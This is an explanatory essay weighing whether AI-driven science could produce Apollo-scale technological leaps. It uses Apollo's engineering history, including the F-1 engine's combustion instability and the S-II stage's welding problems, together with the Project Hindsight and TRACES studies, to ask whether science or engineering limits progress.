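# Can AI-driven science produce leaps on the scale of Apollo, and is engineering rather than science the bottleneck?

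## The argument and its terms

AI-driven science is research in which artificial-intelligence (AI) systems do a large share of the work, including reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, writing code, predicting results and, in some laboratories, running the experiments. Forecasters disagree about how much new technology it will produce. A common argument uses the Apollo programme, which landed the first people on the Moon in 1969, as its model of a great technological leap. According to this argument, Apollo's engineers built on existing science, and the hard part was making the machines work. If most leaps are like that, a technology that mainly produces ideas will speed up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck.

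Cheap AI reasoning will change a great deal soon if a shortage of ideas limits progress, but less if building and testing limit it. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. It splits such forecasts into two claims. The first is that AI systems will improve very fast once they automate AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems could build the technologies in a couple of years, which holds only if a shortage of very able workers is the main obstacle. Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has checked the second claim against a particular technology. The same doubt applies to the forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic,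 that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Walker discusses this forecast in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*.

In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data to AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) compares the programme to Apollo and gives its aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised that discoveries would take days or hours instead of years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s moonshot*. Eight months later Kratsios submitted the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), a plan for American research that lists "the speed of atoms" among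 the limits on what AI can do, because cells take time to divide and hardware takes time to manufacture.

### Science, engineering and validation

Science produces knowledge of how the world behaves, such as a law, a mechanism or a measured property. Engineering produces a thing that performs a stated function within limits of cost, weight, time and safety, together with the knowledge its makers gain along the way. Both need validation, which means finding out whether an idea, prediction or design holds in reality, by proof, experiment, trial or full-scale test. A bottleneck is the step that, if sped up, would most increase the output of the whole process. If software proposes a thousand alloys a day and the furnace melts ten, the furnace is the bottleneck, but with a bigger furnace the bottleneck may move to the machine that tests the samples.

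Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, distinguishes science from engineering by purpose. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Science vs. engineering*, he counts work as science if its intended result is a better model of the world, and as engineering if the intended result is a new product, process or design method. An essay in The New Atlantis draws a similar distinction between science, which aims at explanation, and technology, which aims at production.

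The line between science and engineering is harder to draw when someone measures the properties of a new alloy. A laboratory that heats a sample, pulls it until it breaks and publishes the figure is doing science, because its product is a measured property. If a team designing a turbine blade runs the same test on the same machine to learn whether its blade will survive, that is engineering, and the test also validates the design. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* includes a similar example from Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, in which chemical engineers vary reactants, temperature and pressure every day to improve yield, but their experiments still serve design.

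Sorting work into science and engineering by its purpose means that a programme could run thousands of materials tests and still count as needing almost no new science, because engineers ordered the tests. For any leap, it is better to ask whether the builders needed a new law or mechanism, and how much they had to measure for themselves.

An engine fix that works before anyone can explain it is easier to classify. The F-1 engine, which powered the first stage of Apollo's Saturn V rocket, kept shaking itself apart, and engineers tried one change after another until it ran smoothly, for reasons nobody fully understood. This was engineering because it produced a working engine. Repeated firings validated the fix, and whoever later explains it is doing science. Drexler points out that a single failed prediction can refute a theory, whereas one successful design can vindicate a concept after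 any number of failures. A project can therefore succeed with some of its science missing, which people who say that Apollo used "known science" tend to confuse with having the science at the start.

### The linear model and its critics

Many discussions of science and technology rest on the linear model. As Godin (2006) summarises it in *The Linear model of innovation*, innovation starts with basic research, goes on to applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. The White House traces the model to Vannevar Bush, the presidential adviser whose 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier* made the case for federal funding of basic research. The historian David Edgerton disagrees in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*. He argues that the model is not in Bush's report and that academics invented it, mostly in the 1980s, to describe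 what earlier policymakers had supposedly believed. In his view, no serious analyst held it, because anyone close to the budgets knew that the largest sums went to developing existing techniques.

The linear model also fits the history badly. Most inventions of the early Industrial Revolution needed little or none of the science of their day, according to the essay in The New Atlantis. The chemist Joseph Black described Henry Cort, who found a better way to turn pig iron into wrought iron, as "a plain Englishman without Science". The steam engine contributed more to physics than it had drawn from it. In the later nineteenth century, technology came to rely heavily on science, first in the German chemical industry and then in American company laboratories. But since then, each has influenced the other. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, describe science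 using technology to find new facts and technology using science to invent new forms. However, *In defence of the linear model* (2010) accepts only some of the criticism and attributes much of the rest to loose interpretation of the model.

Like the linear model, the argument from Apollo assumes that the science is complete before the engineers begin, though it credits engineering rather than science. If engineers keep running into scientific questions halfway through a project, then whether the science is "already known" is a matter of degree, and a machine that answers such questions quickly would speed up the engineering too.

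### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Apollo and leaps like it applied science that was already known.
2. The science behind most of the technologies that people now want is known too.
3. So engineering, testing and building limit progress.
4. AI speeds up ideas far more than it speeds up engineering, testing and building.

Conclusion: AI-driven science will not by itself produce Apollo-scale leaps.

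No single author states the whole of this. The chain joins claims from several people, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

*What Neil Armstrong got wrong* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) states premise 1 most plainly. It says Apollo's success depended on good engineering management of many interdependent innovations, "not on scientific revolutions". At its peak the programme employed 400,000 people. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, likewise calls the effort a triumph of management as much as engineering, because planners had to work backward from a fixed launch date to set deadlines for thousands of subsystems. The physics was already old. Epoch AI notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space, though it admits that it picked its examples to make a point.

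Premise 2 has much less support. Edgerton quotes a version limited to British industry. In 1948 Henry Tizard, in effect Britain's chief scientific adviser, said of the country's industrial recovery, "What is of first importance is to apply what is already known." MIT Technology Review accepts premise 1 but denies that it generalises, arguing that curing cancer depends on whole new forms of scientific knowledge. Drexler adds that a scientist may see endless unknowns where an engineer, faced with the same problem and the same body of knowledge, sees ample knowledge to do the job. Two well-informed people could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about premise 2.

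People who work with AI in research tend to hold premises 3 and 4. Writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) supposes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done through a computer, and asks what would then be scarce. DeBardeleben's answer is a "scarcity inversion": hypotheses, code and analyses become abundant, but it remains hard to choose among them, get access to the physical world, validate claims and find an accountable institution to act on them. DeBardeleben raises the objection that capable agents should make choosing and checking easier too, since both involve reasoning, and replies that inference cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. That seems right, but it leaves open how many measurements better reasoning could make unnecessary.

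Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, sorts the obstacles to a scientific or engineering project into five kinds: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Duraisamy argues that AI mainly relieves the first two, so in many problems intelligence is not the main bottleneck. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, writes of the physical, institutional and human processes that set the pace of research: "Currently, AI improves almost none of them." Both appeal to Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps that are not sped up limit how fast the whole process can go. Neither treats this limit as permanent. Blekhman's title includes the word "yet", and Duraisamy allows that advances in intelligence might produce tools that get around the physical obstacles.

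Some steps in this argument are weak. That the science is known does not show that engineering is the limit, because money, politics or permission might be. The space historian Roger Launius, quoted in MIT Technology Review, says the problems for which people most often want a new Apollo, such as climate change and poverty, are largely political and social. Premise 4 is only a comparison. If AI made ideas a hundred times faster and engineering five times faster, premise 4 would be true, but Apollo-scale leaps might still come in quick succession. The argument needs the stronger claim that AI's help with engineering, testing and building is small. The words "by itself" also make the conclusion trivial, since nobody thinks a hypothesis is enough to produce a working machine. The conclusion worth testing is that AI-driven science will not make such leaps much more frequent or much quicker.

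The main contrary view is that engineering is itself largely thinking, so AI will speed it up too. In *The Platform*, Drexler divides the process of creating a working technology into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and expects advancing AI to accelerate all five. Drexler writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that the physical principles of atomically precise manufacturing are straightforward, that design will be the bottleneck, and that AI will therefore set the pace.

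### What counts as an Apollo-scale leap

An Apollo-scale leap is a capability that is new, goes far beyond existing practice, works reliably in the world, and does so within about a decade of the decision to build it. Apollo provides a rough standard for each of these four criteria.

A leap on the scale of Apollo has to be a large advance. When President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, NASA did not know how it would carry one out, according to one of the agency's monographs. The leap also has to produce working hardware. DeBardeleben mentions a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, that OpenAI produced with up to 10,000 AI agents. The proof does not meet this criterion, however great an achievement it is in mathematics, and neither would a brilliant design that nobody has built.

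Reliability is a matter of degree. *Enchanted Rendezvous* quotes Kennedy's goal as including "returning him safely to earth", so one lucky arrival would not have been enough. But the standard then was loose. About 20% of launches failed between Sputnik in 1957 and July 1969, compared with about 3.5% of large-rocket launches between 2000 and 2019. A fair reading of reliability is that the thing must work repeatedly, at a failure rate its users will accept. Kennedy allowed less than nine years, counted from the decision to build, which is the starting point used here. Counted from Tsiolkovsky's calculation, the Moon landing took 66 years.

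The list does not include usefulness. MIT Technology Review judges that Apollo did little to change human society, while satellites, which grew in number from 116 in July 1969 to more than 2,100 fifty years later, reshaped daily life without any single leap after the first ones. AI could therefore matter enormously through many smaller gains without ever producing a leap on Apollo's scale. The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of research. That is a change in a rate, so the programme could fully meet its target without producing any one new capability of Apollo's size.

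### Three kinds of AI

The "AI" in premise 4 covers three different things. Specialised prediction models learn to give one kind of answer from a large body of data. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and other models forecast the weather. These models depend on earlier physical work, and Duraisamy guesses that AlphaFold's training data took 100,000 PhD-years to produce. AI agents are language models that use tools to pursue a goal, planning and carrying out many steps by themselves. Google's Co-Scientist debates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, and human experts then choose which to test in the laboratory. Sakana AI's AI Scientist goes from an idea through code and experiments to a draft paper. It works in a computational loop, meaning that it produces and checks its ideas inside a computer, with no physical experiment. Automated laboratories,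 or self-driving labs, use robots to run experiments chosen by software and return the results to it. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, synthesises inorganic materials.

Premise 4 best fits the prediction models, which supply candidates that others must make and test. It fits agents less well, because they can write engineering software as readily as scientific hypotheses. Automated laboratories are meant to speed up testing, which the argument treats as slow. The White House thinks they could cut the time a new material takes to get from laboratory to deployment, now roughly 20 years, by a factor of ten. DeBardeleben expects them to help most where people can standardise the specimens, protocols and instruments, and much less where the work depends on large facilities or on observations that nobody can repeat.

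## Apollo: what was known in 1961 and what had to be made to work

Apollo ought to be the easiest case for premise 1, the claim that great leaps apply science already known, because President Kennedy set a deadline for the Moon landing. Haigh (2019) points out in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* that fundamental breakthroughs cannot be scheduled, so NASA spent its money on pushing existing technologies further. Where two methods would both work, NASA chose the better-proven, more expensive one. The engineering record mostly supports Haigh, but in several places the builders lacked the science they needed and had to discover it or manage without it.

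### The physics of the journey

By 1961, the laws that govern a flight to the Moon had been known for decades. Newton's mechanics gives the path of a spacecraft under the pull of the Earth and the Moon, and satellites had been orbiting the Earth as it predicts since 1957. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation of 1903 gives the amount of fuel needed. But in May 1961 the American programme had only 15 minutes of experience with crewed spaceflight, by NASA's count.

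The rocket equation is

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total change in speed the rocket can achieve, vₑ is the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine, m₀ is the mass at lift-off, m₁ is the mass left when the fuel is gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. The equation can be rearranged as m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ), where e is about 2.718. For a given exhaust speed and final mass, each extra kilometre per second of Δv therefore multiplies the required lift-off mass by the same factor.

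An online calculator, *The Rocket Equation*, gives the required change in speed as about 9.4 km/s for low Earth orbit and 12.5 km/s for a flight to the Moon. Apollo 11 set off for the Moon at a little over 24,000 miles an hour, or about 10.7 km/s, according to Haigh. Losses during the climb account for most of the difference. A rocket rising vertically burns fuel just to hold itself up, and Shortt (2017) explains that this uses more fuel than overcoming air resistance does, which is why rockets tip towards the horizontal as early as they can.

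Exhaust speed depends mainly on the propellants. Engineers usually quote it as specific impulse, in seconds, and multiplying that by 9.81 gives metres per second. The F-1 engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) gives its specific impulse as 265 seconds at sea level and 305 at high altitude, or about 2.6 and 3.0 km/s. Even at the better figure, 12.5 km/s divided by 3.0 km/s is 4.17, and e to the power 4.17 is about 65. A single-stage rocket would have to weigh 65 times as much at lift-off as when its tanks ran dry, so the tanks, engines, structure, crew and cargo would have to fit into about 1.5% of the starting mass.

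Nobody can build that. A more realistic assumption is that the empty tanks, engines and structure make up a tenth of a stage's mass. Engineers solve the problem by dividing the rocket into stages and dropping each one when it is empty, so that the remaining fuel does not have to accelerate dead weight. Liquid hydrogen also gives 40% more thrust per pound of fuel burned than kerosene, according to the National Academies' *Engineering and the Advancement of Human Welfare*, which corresponds to an exhaust speed of about 4.2 km/s. In the three-stage designs below, the first stage supplies 3.5 km/s and the upper two supply 4.5 km/s each.

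| Design | Payload as a share of lift-off mass |
|---|---|
| One stage, kerosene | None: 1.5% of the mass is left, and the structure needs 10% |
| One stage, hydrogen | None: 5% is left |
| Three stages, all kerosene | 0.4% |
| Three stages, hydrogen in the upper two | 1.7% |

In the last design, 88% of the lift-off mass is propellant. Real rockets are similar. The astronaut Don Pettit writes in *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* that a rocket bound for Earth orbit is 85 to 90% propellant and less than 2% payload.

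Anyone with a slide rule could have done these calculations in 1961, and the Saturn V used this arrangement, with kerosene in the first stage and hydrogen in the second and third. The calculations also showed that existing engines were too weak. The rocket weighed about 6.1 million pounds, so it needed more thrust than that to leave the ground, plus a good margin to avoid wasting fuel in a slow climb. The largest American engine in production gave 150,000 pounds. Fifty of those would have matched the 7.5 million pounds that the Saturn V's first stage eventually produced with five F-1s.

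### The F-1 engine

The F-1 engine began in 1955 as an Air Force project, before there was a rocket or a mission for it, according to *Stages to Saturn*, a NASA history (Bilstein, 1980). NASA took it over in 1958 and told its maker, Rocketdyne, to stay within past experience by using conventional propellants and proven types of component. One executive called it "a big dumb engine". Robert Biggs, a lead development engineer on the F-1, agreed in a lecture printed in *Remembering the Giants* (Fisher and Rahman, 2009) that, apart from its size, the engine used much the same technology as a ballistic missile's. But it had ten times the thrust of the largest production engine and twice the chamber pressure, and nobody knew how to make propellant burn evenly at that scale.

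An engine of this kind sprays its propellants through an injector, a metal plate at the head of the combustion chamber. The F-1's was about a metre across, with 3,700 holes for kerosene and 2,600 for liquid oxygen. Combustion instability begins when a small change in pressure disturbs these sprays, and more fuel briefly burns in one part of the chamber than in another. The extra heat raises the pressure there and sends a wave through the gas. If the wave reaches fresh fuel at the right moment, the next burst of combustion strengthens it. In the F-1 the wave usually spun round the chamber about 500 times a second. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine's development for NASA, recalled that the instability could burn through the thrust chamber in milliseconds.

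Between January 1959 and May 1960, Rocketdyne fired full-size F-1 injectors 44 times at a million pounds of thrust. Twenty of the firings became unstable spontaneously, with pressure swings well above the average chamber pressure. It then tried a scaled-up version of the injector from its smaller H-1 engine, which had been more stable, but that was unstable too. Early in 1961 Donald Hornig, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, reportedly suggested that the F-1 might be too big to work. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, replied that every engine he knew of had had similar troubles. Instability destroyed an engine on the test stand on 28 June 1962, and it later destroyed two more.

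That November Wernher von Braun, director of the NASA centre in charge of the Saturn rockets, explained the difficulty to headquarters in a memo that Bilstein quotes. Ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of the process. Without design criteria, engine makers had to take "almost a completely empirical approach". This was slow and expensive, and they learned little from it because a cure for one engine usually did not work on another.

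By then NASA and Rocketdyne had begun Project First, an all-out effort that ran from October 1962 to September 1966. It aimed to make a stable F-1 on schedule and to find out which features of design and operation make liquid-fuelled engines stable in general. Oefelein and Yang count about 2,000 full-scale tests in the project, out of some 3,200 in the whole development of the engine. The engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 layouts of baffles, which are copper fins that stick out from the plate and divide it into compartments. But more than 90% of the tests used one family of patterns, with baffles that made 13 compartments.

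Theory helped the engineers decide what to change. Researchers at Princeton had shown that the sprays could sustain a spinning wave only if most of the burning took place close to the injector, where the oxygen vapour was still uneven. So the engineers tried to move the burning farther from the injector. They widened the fuel holes so that the fuel came out more slowly and in larger drops, which take longer to evaporate and burn. With the baffles in place, an engine that had never recovered from a disturbance usually recovered in less than half a second. They later tilted the oxygen jets beside the baffles away from the metal, which cut the typical recovery time from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13.

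Proving that a change had worked was hard because the instability came at random. Biggs recalls that it struck in about a tenth of the engine tests in the first year, when the F-1 was still running at reduced thrust. If that is the true rate, ten clean firings in a row would happen by luck about a third of the time, and with five engines on every rocket, about four launches in ten would have at least one unstable engine. Rocketdyne therefore set off small bombs inside the running engine. A charge of less than a gram of powder produced a pressure pulse about as large as the chamber's average pressure, and instruments timed how long the gas took to settle. In early tests the oscillation could last more than 1.6 seconds. The requirement became 45 milliseconds, and the final injector met it consistently.

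NASA approved the flight version of the injector in January 1965, and the engine completed qualification in September 1966. Sixty-five F-1s flew on 13 Saturn Vs, and none went unstable.

The explanation was still incomplete. The engineers knew that no injector without baffles ever damped out a disturbance, whatever its pattern of holes, but they could only guess at the full reason. They also found no consistent link between the number of compartments and the speed of recovery, and they never solved a milder 500-cycle "buzz". In 1967 William Brennan, a senior Rocketdyne engineer, told an engineering society that the causes of instability were "still not completely understood". A quarter of a century later, Oefelein and Yang still considered data from full-scale firings the largest and most reliable source of information for designers.

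The F-1 had another fault that nobody explained. In four tests, a vane in the liquid-oxygen pump broke and destroyed the engine, each time between 107 and 111 seconds into the run. Biggs says that two exhaustive investigations found no reason for the timing, and Rocketdyne attributed it to coincidence. The company made changes to reduce wear and limited each impeller to 3,500 seconds of use on the ground. No flight engine ever ran for more than 800 seconds, and the pumps worked on every flight.

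### The second stage

North American Aviation's trouble with the second stage, the S-II, came mostly from weight. According to NASA's slide set *Saturn V*, designers could carry one more kilogram of payload by removing 14 kilograms from the first stage, 4 from the second or 1 from the third. As the Apollo spacecraft grew heavier, they had to cut weight from the S-II, because the third stage was already in production and trimming the first would have added too little payload for the effort.

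Its designers had already saved weight by separating the two propellant tanks with one insulated dome, the common bulkhead, instead of two. Liquid hydrogen at −253°C sat on one side and liquid oxygen, about 70 degrees warmer, on the other. NASA doubted that anyone could make such a dome ten metres across, and insisted on keeping a conventional design in reserve. No existing technique could form the dome's curved aluminium wedges, so North American shaped each one in a water tank with three explosive blasts. The finished skins were so thin that they sagged. Workers inflated the lower one with air and held the upper one in shape with a vacuum bell while they cut the honeycomb insulation to fit between them.

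Welding was the next problem. The S-II had nearly a kilometre of welds, many of them accurate to a third of a millimetre. Its designers wanted an alloy that was strong in extreme cold, but welders generally avoided that alloy. In one early attempt to join two tank sections, the team had finished 80% of the seam when the heat made the rest balloon out of shape. The team solved the problem with drier air, a clean room, automatic welders and a method borrowed from the first stage, in which the tank turned past a fixed welding head. North American did not make a flawless weld between the top dome and the tank wall until January 1968, when it had only about half a dozen stages left to build.

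Inspectors could not promise that those long welds would be perfect, so the engineers needed to know how large a crack could be before it began to grow, which was partly a scientific question. They analysed aluminium with similar cracks and calculated the pressure it would withstand. Then they filled every second-stage tank with liquid hydrogen at 5% above the highest pressure it would undergo in flight, reasoning that a crack that did not grow under that load would not grow under a smaller one. The National Academies describe this work as a considerable advance for fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks spread.

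Two complete S-II test stages broke up. The first failed in a strength test in September 1965, at 144% of its design limit. The second burst in May 1966 because technicians pressurised its hydrogen tank, unaware that the tank's sensors and relief switches had been disconnected. Von Braun saw nothing basically wrong with the design and blamed management, procedure and human error. His deputy, Eberhard Rees, had warned in December 1965 that the state of the S-II might delay the landing past the end of the decade. Better knowledge of rocket physics would not have shortened any of these delays.

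### Guidance

Guidance owed more to existing work. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, too long for a pilot on Earth to steer a landing, and the Moon blocks signals to any craft behind it. Apollo used inertial navigation instead. Gyroscopes and accelerometers sensed changes in direction and speed, and a computer combined these readings with calculations of the Earth's and Moon's gravity that mathematicians had made before the flight. Engineers had developed the method in the 1950s and were just starting to install it in aircraft, submarines and missiles when Apollo began.

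The new part was fitting a reliable computer into a spacecraft. Each guidance computer used about 5,000 simple microchips. Haigh says Apollo's demand lowered the price of a chip from around $1,000 to about $20, years before chips could compete in ordinary products. The programmers, led by Margaret Hamilton, also had to write code that would work the first time, and Haigh credits the programme with helping to develop the methods of software engineering. Chips and programs both existed in some form before Apollo, and the programme made them dependable enough for a crew of three to rely on for their lives.

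### All-up testing and systems management

Rocket engineers had traditionally tested a new rocket one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top, and added live upper stages only after the lower ones had flown successfully. In 1963 NASA switched to all-up testing, in which every stage is live on the first flight. This saves launches and time, and it tests how the stages affect one another. It also makes a failure harder to diagnose, and a fault in a lower stage can destroy everything above it.

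NASA could take that risk because it had done so much testing before the flight. Rocketdyne fired each F-1 for 40 seconds and again for the full 165 seconds of a mission. Technicians then mounted five engines in a finished first stage and fired them together for 125 seconds. In one of these stage tests, fuel leaked and caught fire because a mechanic had connected a hydraulic line over a cover left on its port. The fire contributed to the loss of two engines, but Biggs thinks the test probably prevented a disaster in flight, and that only a test of the complete stage would have found the fault. Officials had expected half of the first ten launches of the Saturn I, the Saturn V's smaller predecessor, to fail. All ten succeeded, and NASA lost no rockets in the other 22 Saturn launches.

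The first Saturn V flew without a crew in November 1967 and did well. On the second flight, Apollo 6, the first stage shook lengthwise for about 35 seconds, an oscillation that engineers call pogo. Two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart in orbit. NASA traces the first shutdown and the failed restart to igniter fuel lines that broke in a vacuum. The other second-stage engine stopped because a command to close was sent to its oxygen valve by mistake. Engineers reproduced the faults on the ground and stopped the pogo by putting helium gas into cavities in the propellant lines to absorb changes in pressure. The third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968.

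They found the causes so quickly partly because they had records of what every part was supposed to do. Systems management means keeping the designs, schedules and connections of separately made parts consistent, and the Saturn V alone had about 6 million parts. NASA's managers picked a few hundred critical milestones for each area of the programme, and contractors reported their progress on them every month. Most projects fell behind, and the managers stepped in when they did. At the peak, Apollo's 400,000 people worked at three main space centres and 20,000 contractor sites. Rocketdyne had 11,000 employees when Kennedy announced the goal, 20,000 in 1965 and 9,000 by the first landing.

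In January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft on the ground killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for 20 months. Investigators blamed poor wiring, a flawed escape system and the use of pure oxygen in the cabin. Gene Kranz, a mission controller, told the team afterwards that they had been too keen on the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day. The danger of fire in pure oxygen was already well known, so this was a failure to act on known science.

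### What Apollo inherited

Kennedy's deadline makes Apollo look faster than it was. According to Biggs, Rocketdyne first tested a complete F-1 engine on 25 May 1961, the day Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing. The engine took about eleven years to go from the start of the Air Force project to qualification for crewed flight, longer than Kennedy allowed for the whole program.

Von Braun had earlier led the development of the V-2, which Germany fired at London in 1944. After the war North American took the V-2's engine as the starting point for its Navaho cruise missile. Navaho never entered service, but its engine work led to the engines of the Redstone, Thor, Jupiter and Atlas missiles, and North American's engine division became Rocketdyne. The missile programmes also supplied Apollo with inertial guidance and much of its management. The Navy developed PERT, a method engineers still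 use to plan large projects, for its Polaris missile submarines.

Apollo was a leap made within a decade of the decision to build it. But at the time of that decision, one of the slowest components was already being tested, and thousands of people had spent fifteen years learning to build large rockets. A country with the same scientific knowledge but none of that experience could hardly have met the deadline. This supports the argument from Apollo in one respect, since engineering knowledge was scarce. It also means that the eight years from Kennedy's request to the landing are a poor guide to how long such a leap takes without that experience.

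### What Apollo had to find out

The Moon's surface was the most obvious unknown. In 1961 nobody could be sure how deep the dust was or how much weight it would bear. NASA's Ranger probes sent back close-up photographs in 1964 and 1965 before crashing, and Surveyor 1 landed softly in June 1966, showing that the ground would hold a spacecraft. The lunar lander's designers could not wait for these results, so they gave it wide footpads and legs strong enough to handle steep slopes, deep dust and, according to the National Academies, about 500 other combinations of terrain and landing conditions.

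NASA also needed to know how much radiation a crew would receive while passing through the belts of charged particles around the Earth, which American scientists had discovered only in 1958, with instruments on the country's first satellites. The textbooks of 1961 did not cover this problem, the cracks in aluminium or the waves in the F-1.

Everything on the list is a mechanism or a measured property, and Apollo's planners could draw up the whole mission without any new law of nature. So premise 1 is true of Apollo if "the science was known" means that the fundamental physics was known, but not if it means that the builders needed no new knowledge of how the world behaves. Combustion instability alone is enough to refute that stronger reading. People who cite Apollo in support of the argument usually need only the weaker one.

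Project First is harder to classify because one of its two stated aims was engineering and the other was science. Most of the effort went into engineering. More than nine-tenths of its tests refined one family of injectors for one engine, and the criterion for success was a recovery time of 45 milliseconds. The programme also paid for scientific work, including a research engine built as a slice of the F-1's chamber, high-speed films of burning sprays taken through transparent walls, and theoretical studies at Princeton. The idea of moving the fire away from the injector rested partly on this work. The bomb tests provided validation for both aims by showing whether an engine was fit to fly and giving the theorists a disturbance of known size to study.

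The F-1 also complicates premise 3, that engineering, testing and building are the limit on progress. Testing took up most of those four years because, according to von Braun's memo, engineers had no theory good enough to design from. A reliable way to calculate stability from the shape of an injector would have made many of the 2,000 firings unnecessary, whether it came from a physicist in 1955 or, as some now hope, from software. But no theory of rockets would have kept the S-II's seams clean during welding. So even in Apollo, the argument's best example, better ideas would have shortened one of the two kinds of slow work. Von Braun wanted theory as well as tests, and in the same memo he asked for more basic research and suggested that universities put PhD candidates to work on combustion instability.

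## Which technologies waited for science, and which for engineering

Apollo is a single case, and people cite it because it succeeded. Finding out whether most large advances apply old science requires examining many technologies. Two American government agencies tried this in the 1960s by tracing and counting the sources of recent inventions, but one found mostly engineering and the other mostly science.

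### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology. In July 1965 it set up Project Hindsight to find out what its weapons had gained from the money. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), describes how teams of specialists studied 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a night-vision scope and the C-141 transport aircraft. They compared each system with the equipment it replaced and listed the science and technology that the older equipment lacked. Then, using old files and hundreds of interviews, they traced each item back to the "events" behind it. An event was a new idea together with the work that first tested it. One component might depend on a single event or on a long chain of them.

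The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Most of the science had a military purpose from the start. Undirected science, done only to extend knowledge, accounted for 0.3% of the events, or about two.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering credits the improvements in each weapon to 100, 200 or 300 fairly minor advances that engineers had fitted together, not to any single breakthrough. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Apollo worked in much the same way, and this is the best statistical support for premise 1.

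The same report also contains evidence that science mattered. Four groups of scientific events were important to many of the systems: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of that work was independent of any particular weapon, although the people guiding it knew what design engineers were struggling with. The report adds that older science reaches weapons through engineers, who learn Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students and look up the properties of materials in handbooks. The teams counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so none of this older science appears among the 710 events.

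### TRACES

The rival study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), came from the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of undirected research. It covers five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). Researchers at a Chicago institute charted the main events leading to each innovation and sorted the events into non-mission research (which seeks knowledge without regard to its use), mission-oriented research, and development.

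The chart for ferrites begins in 1895 with crystal chemistry. It continues, with gaps of many years, through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. It is busiest in the 1930s and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers became the first to use ferrites commercially.

Across the five innovations, about 70% of the events were non-mission research, 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development. Non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The National Science Foundation concluded that in every case non-mission research provided the starting point for the other work.

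### Why the counts differ

Hindsight's teams looked back only to the end of the Second World War, about 20 years, while some of the TRACES charts reach into the middle of the nineteenth century. Hindsight's own results suggest that a 20-year window would miss much of the undirected research, some of which took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine years for directed basic research. Longer histories do find surprising origins. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes a study that followed high-fructose corn syrup through records from 1932 to 1972 and traced the sweetener to medical research on how cells use energy.

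By a rough calculation from the TRACES figures, Hindsight's 20-year window explains only part of the disagreement. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission research, 20 were mission-oriented research and 10 were development. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened. Removing those leaves 21 non-mission events, about 12 mission-oriented ones and, if all the development came later, 10 development events. Hindsight's cut-off would therefore have lowered the non-mission share in TRACES from 70% to about 48%, still far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

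The choice of subjects probably explains more of the difference. Most of Hindsight's weapons were improved versions of something that already existed, and Hindsight didn't count whatever a weapon shared with its predecessor. Minuteman II needed fewer new events than Lance, a battlefield missile that replaced a much cruder rocket. TRACES covered innovations that were the first of their kind and stopped at their introduction, before the long run of improvements. If TRACES had studied the tenth model of video recorder instead of the first, its chart would have looked much more like Hindsight's.

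Both studies also gave every event the same weight. Hindsight's teams counted the transistor as one event, equal to a better way of sealing a joint, although it changed almost every electronic system built afterwards. TRACES erred in the other direction by counting an obscure result in crystal chemistry as much as the first working device. Classification was loose too, because each TRACES team decided for itself what was non-mission research. Chidamber and Kon quote a group of British researchers who gave one another the same facts about an innovation, asked where the idea had come from, and got different answers.

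The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation each had a budget to defend. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the foundation's studies "very unscientific" and accuses the foundation of trying to discredit the Pentagon's results in advance.

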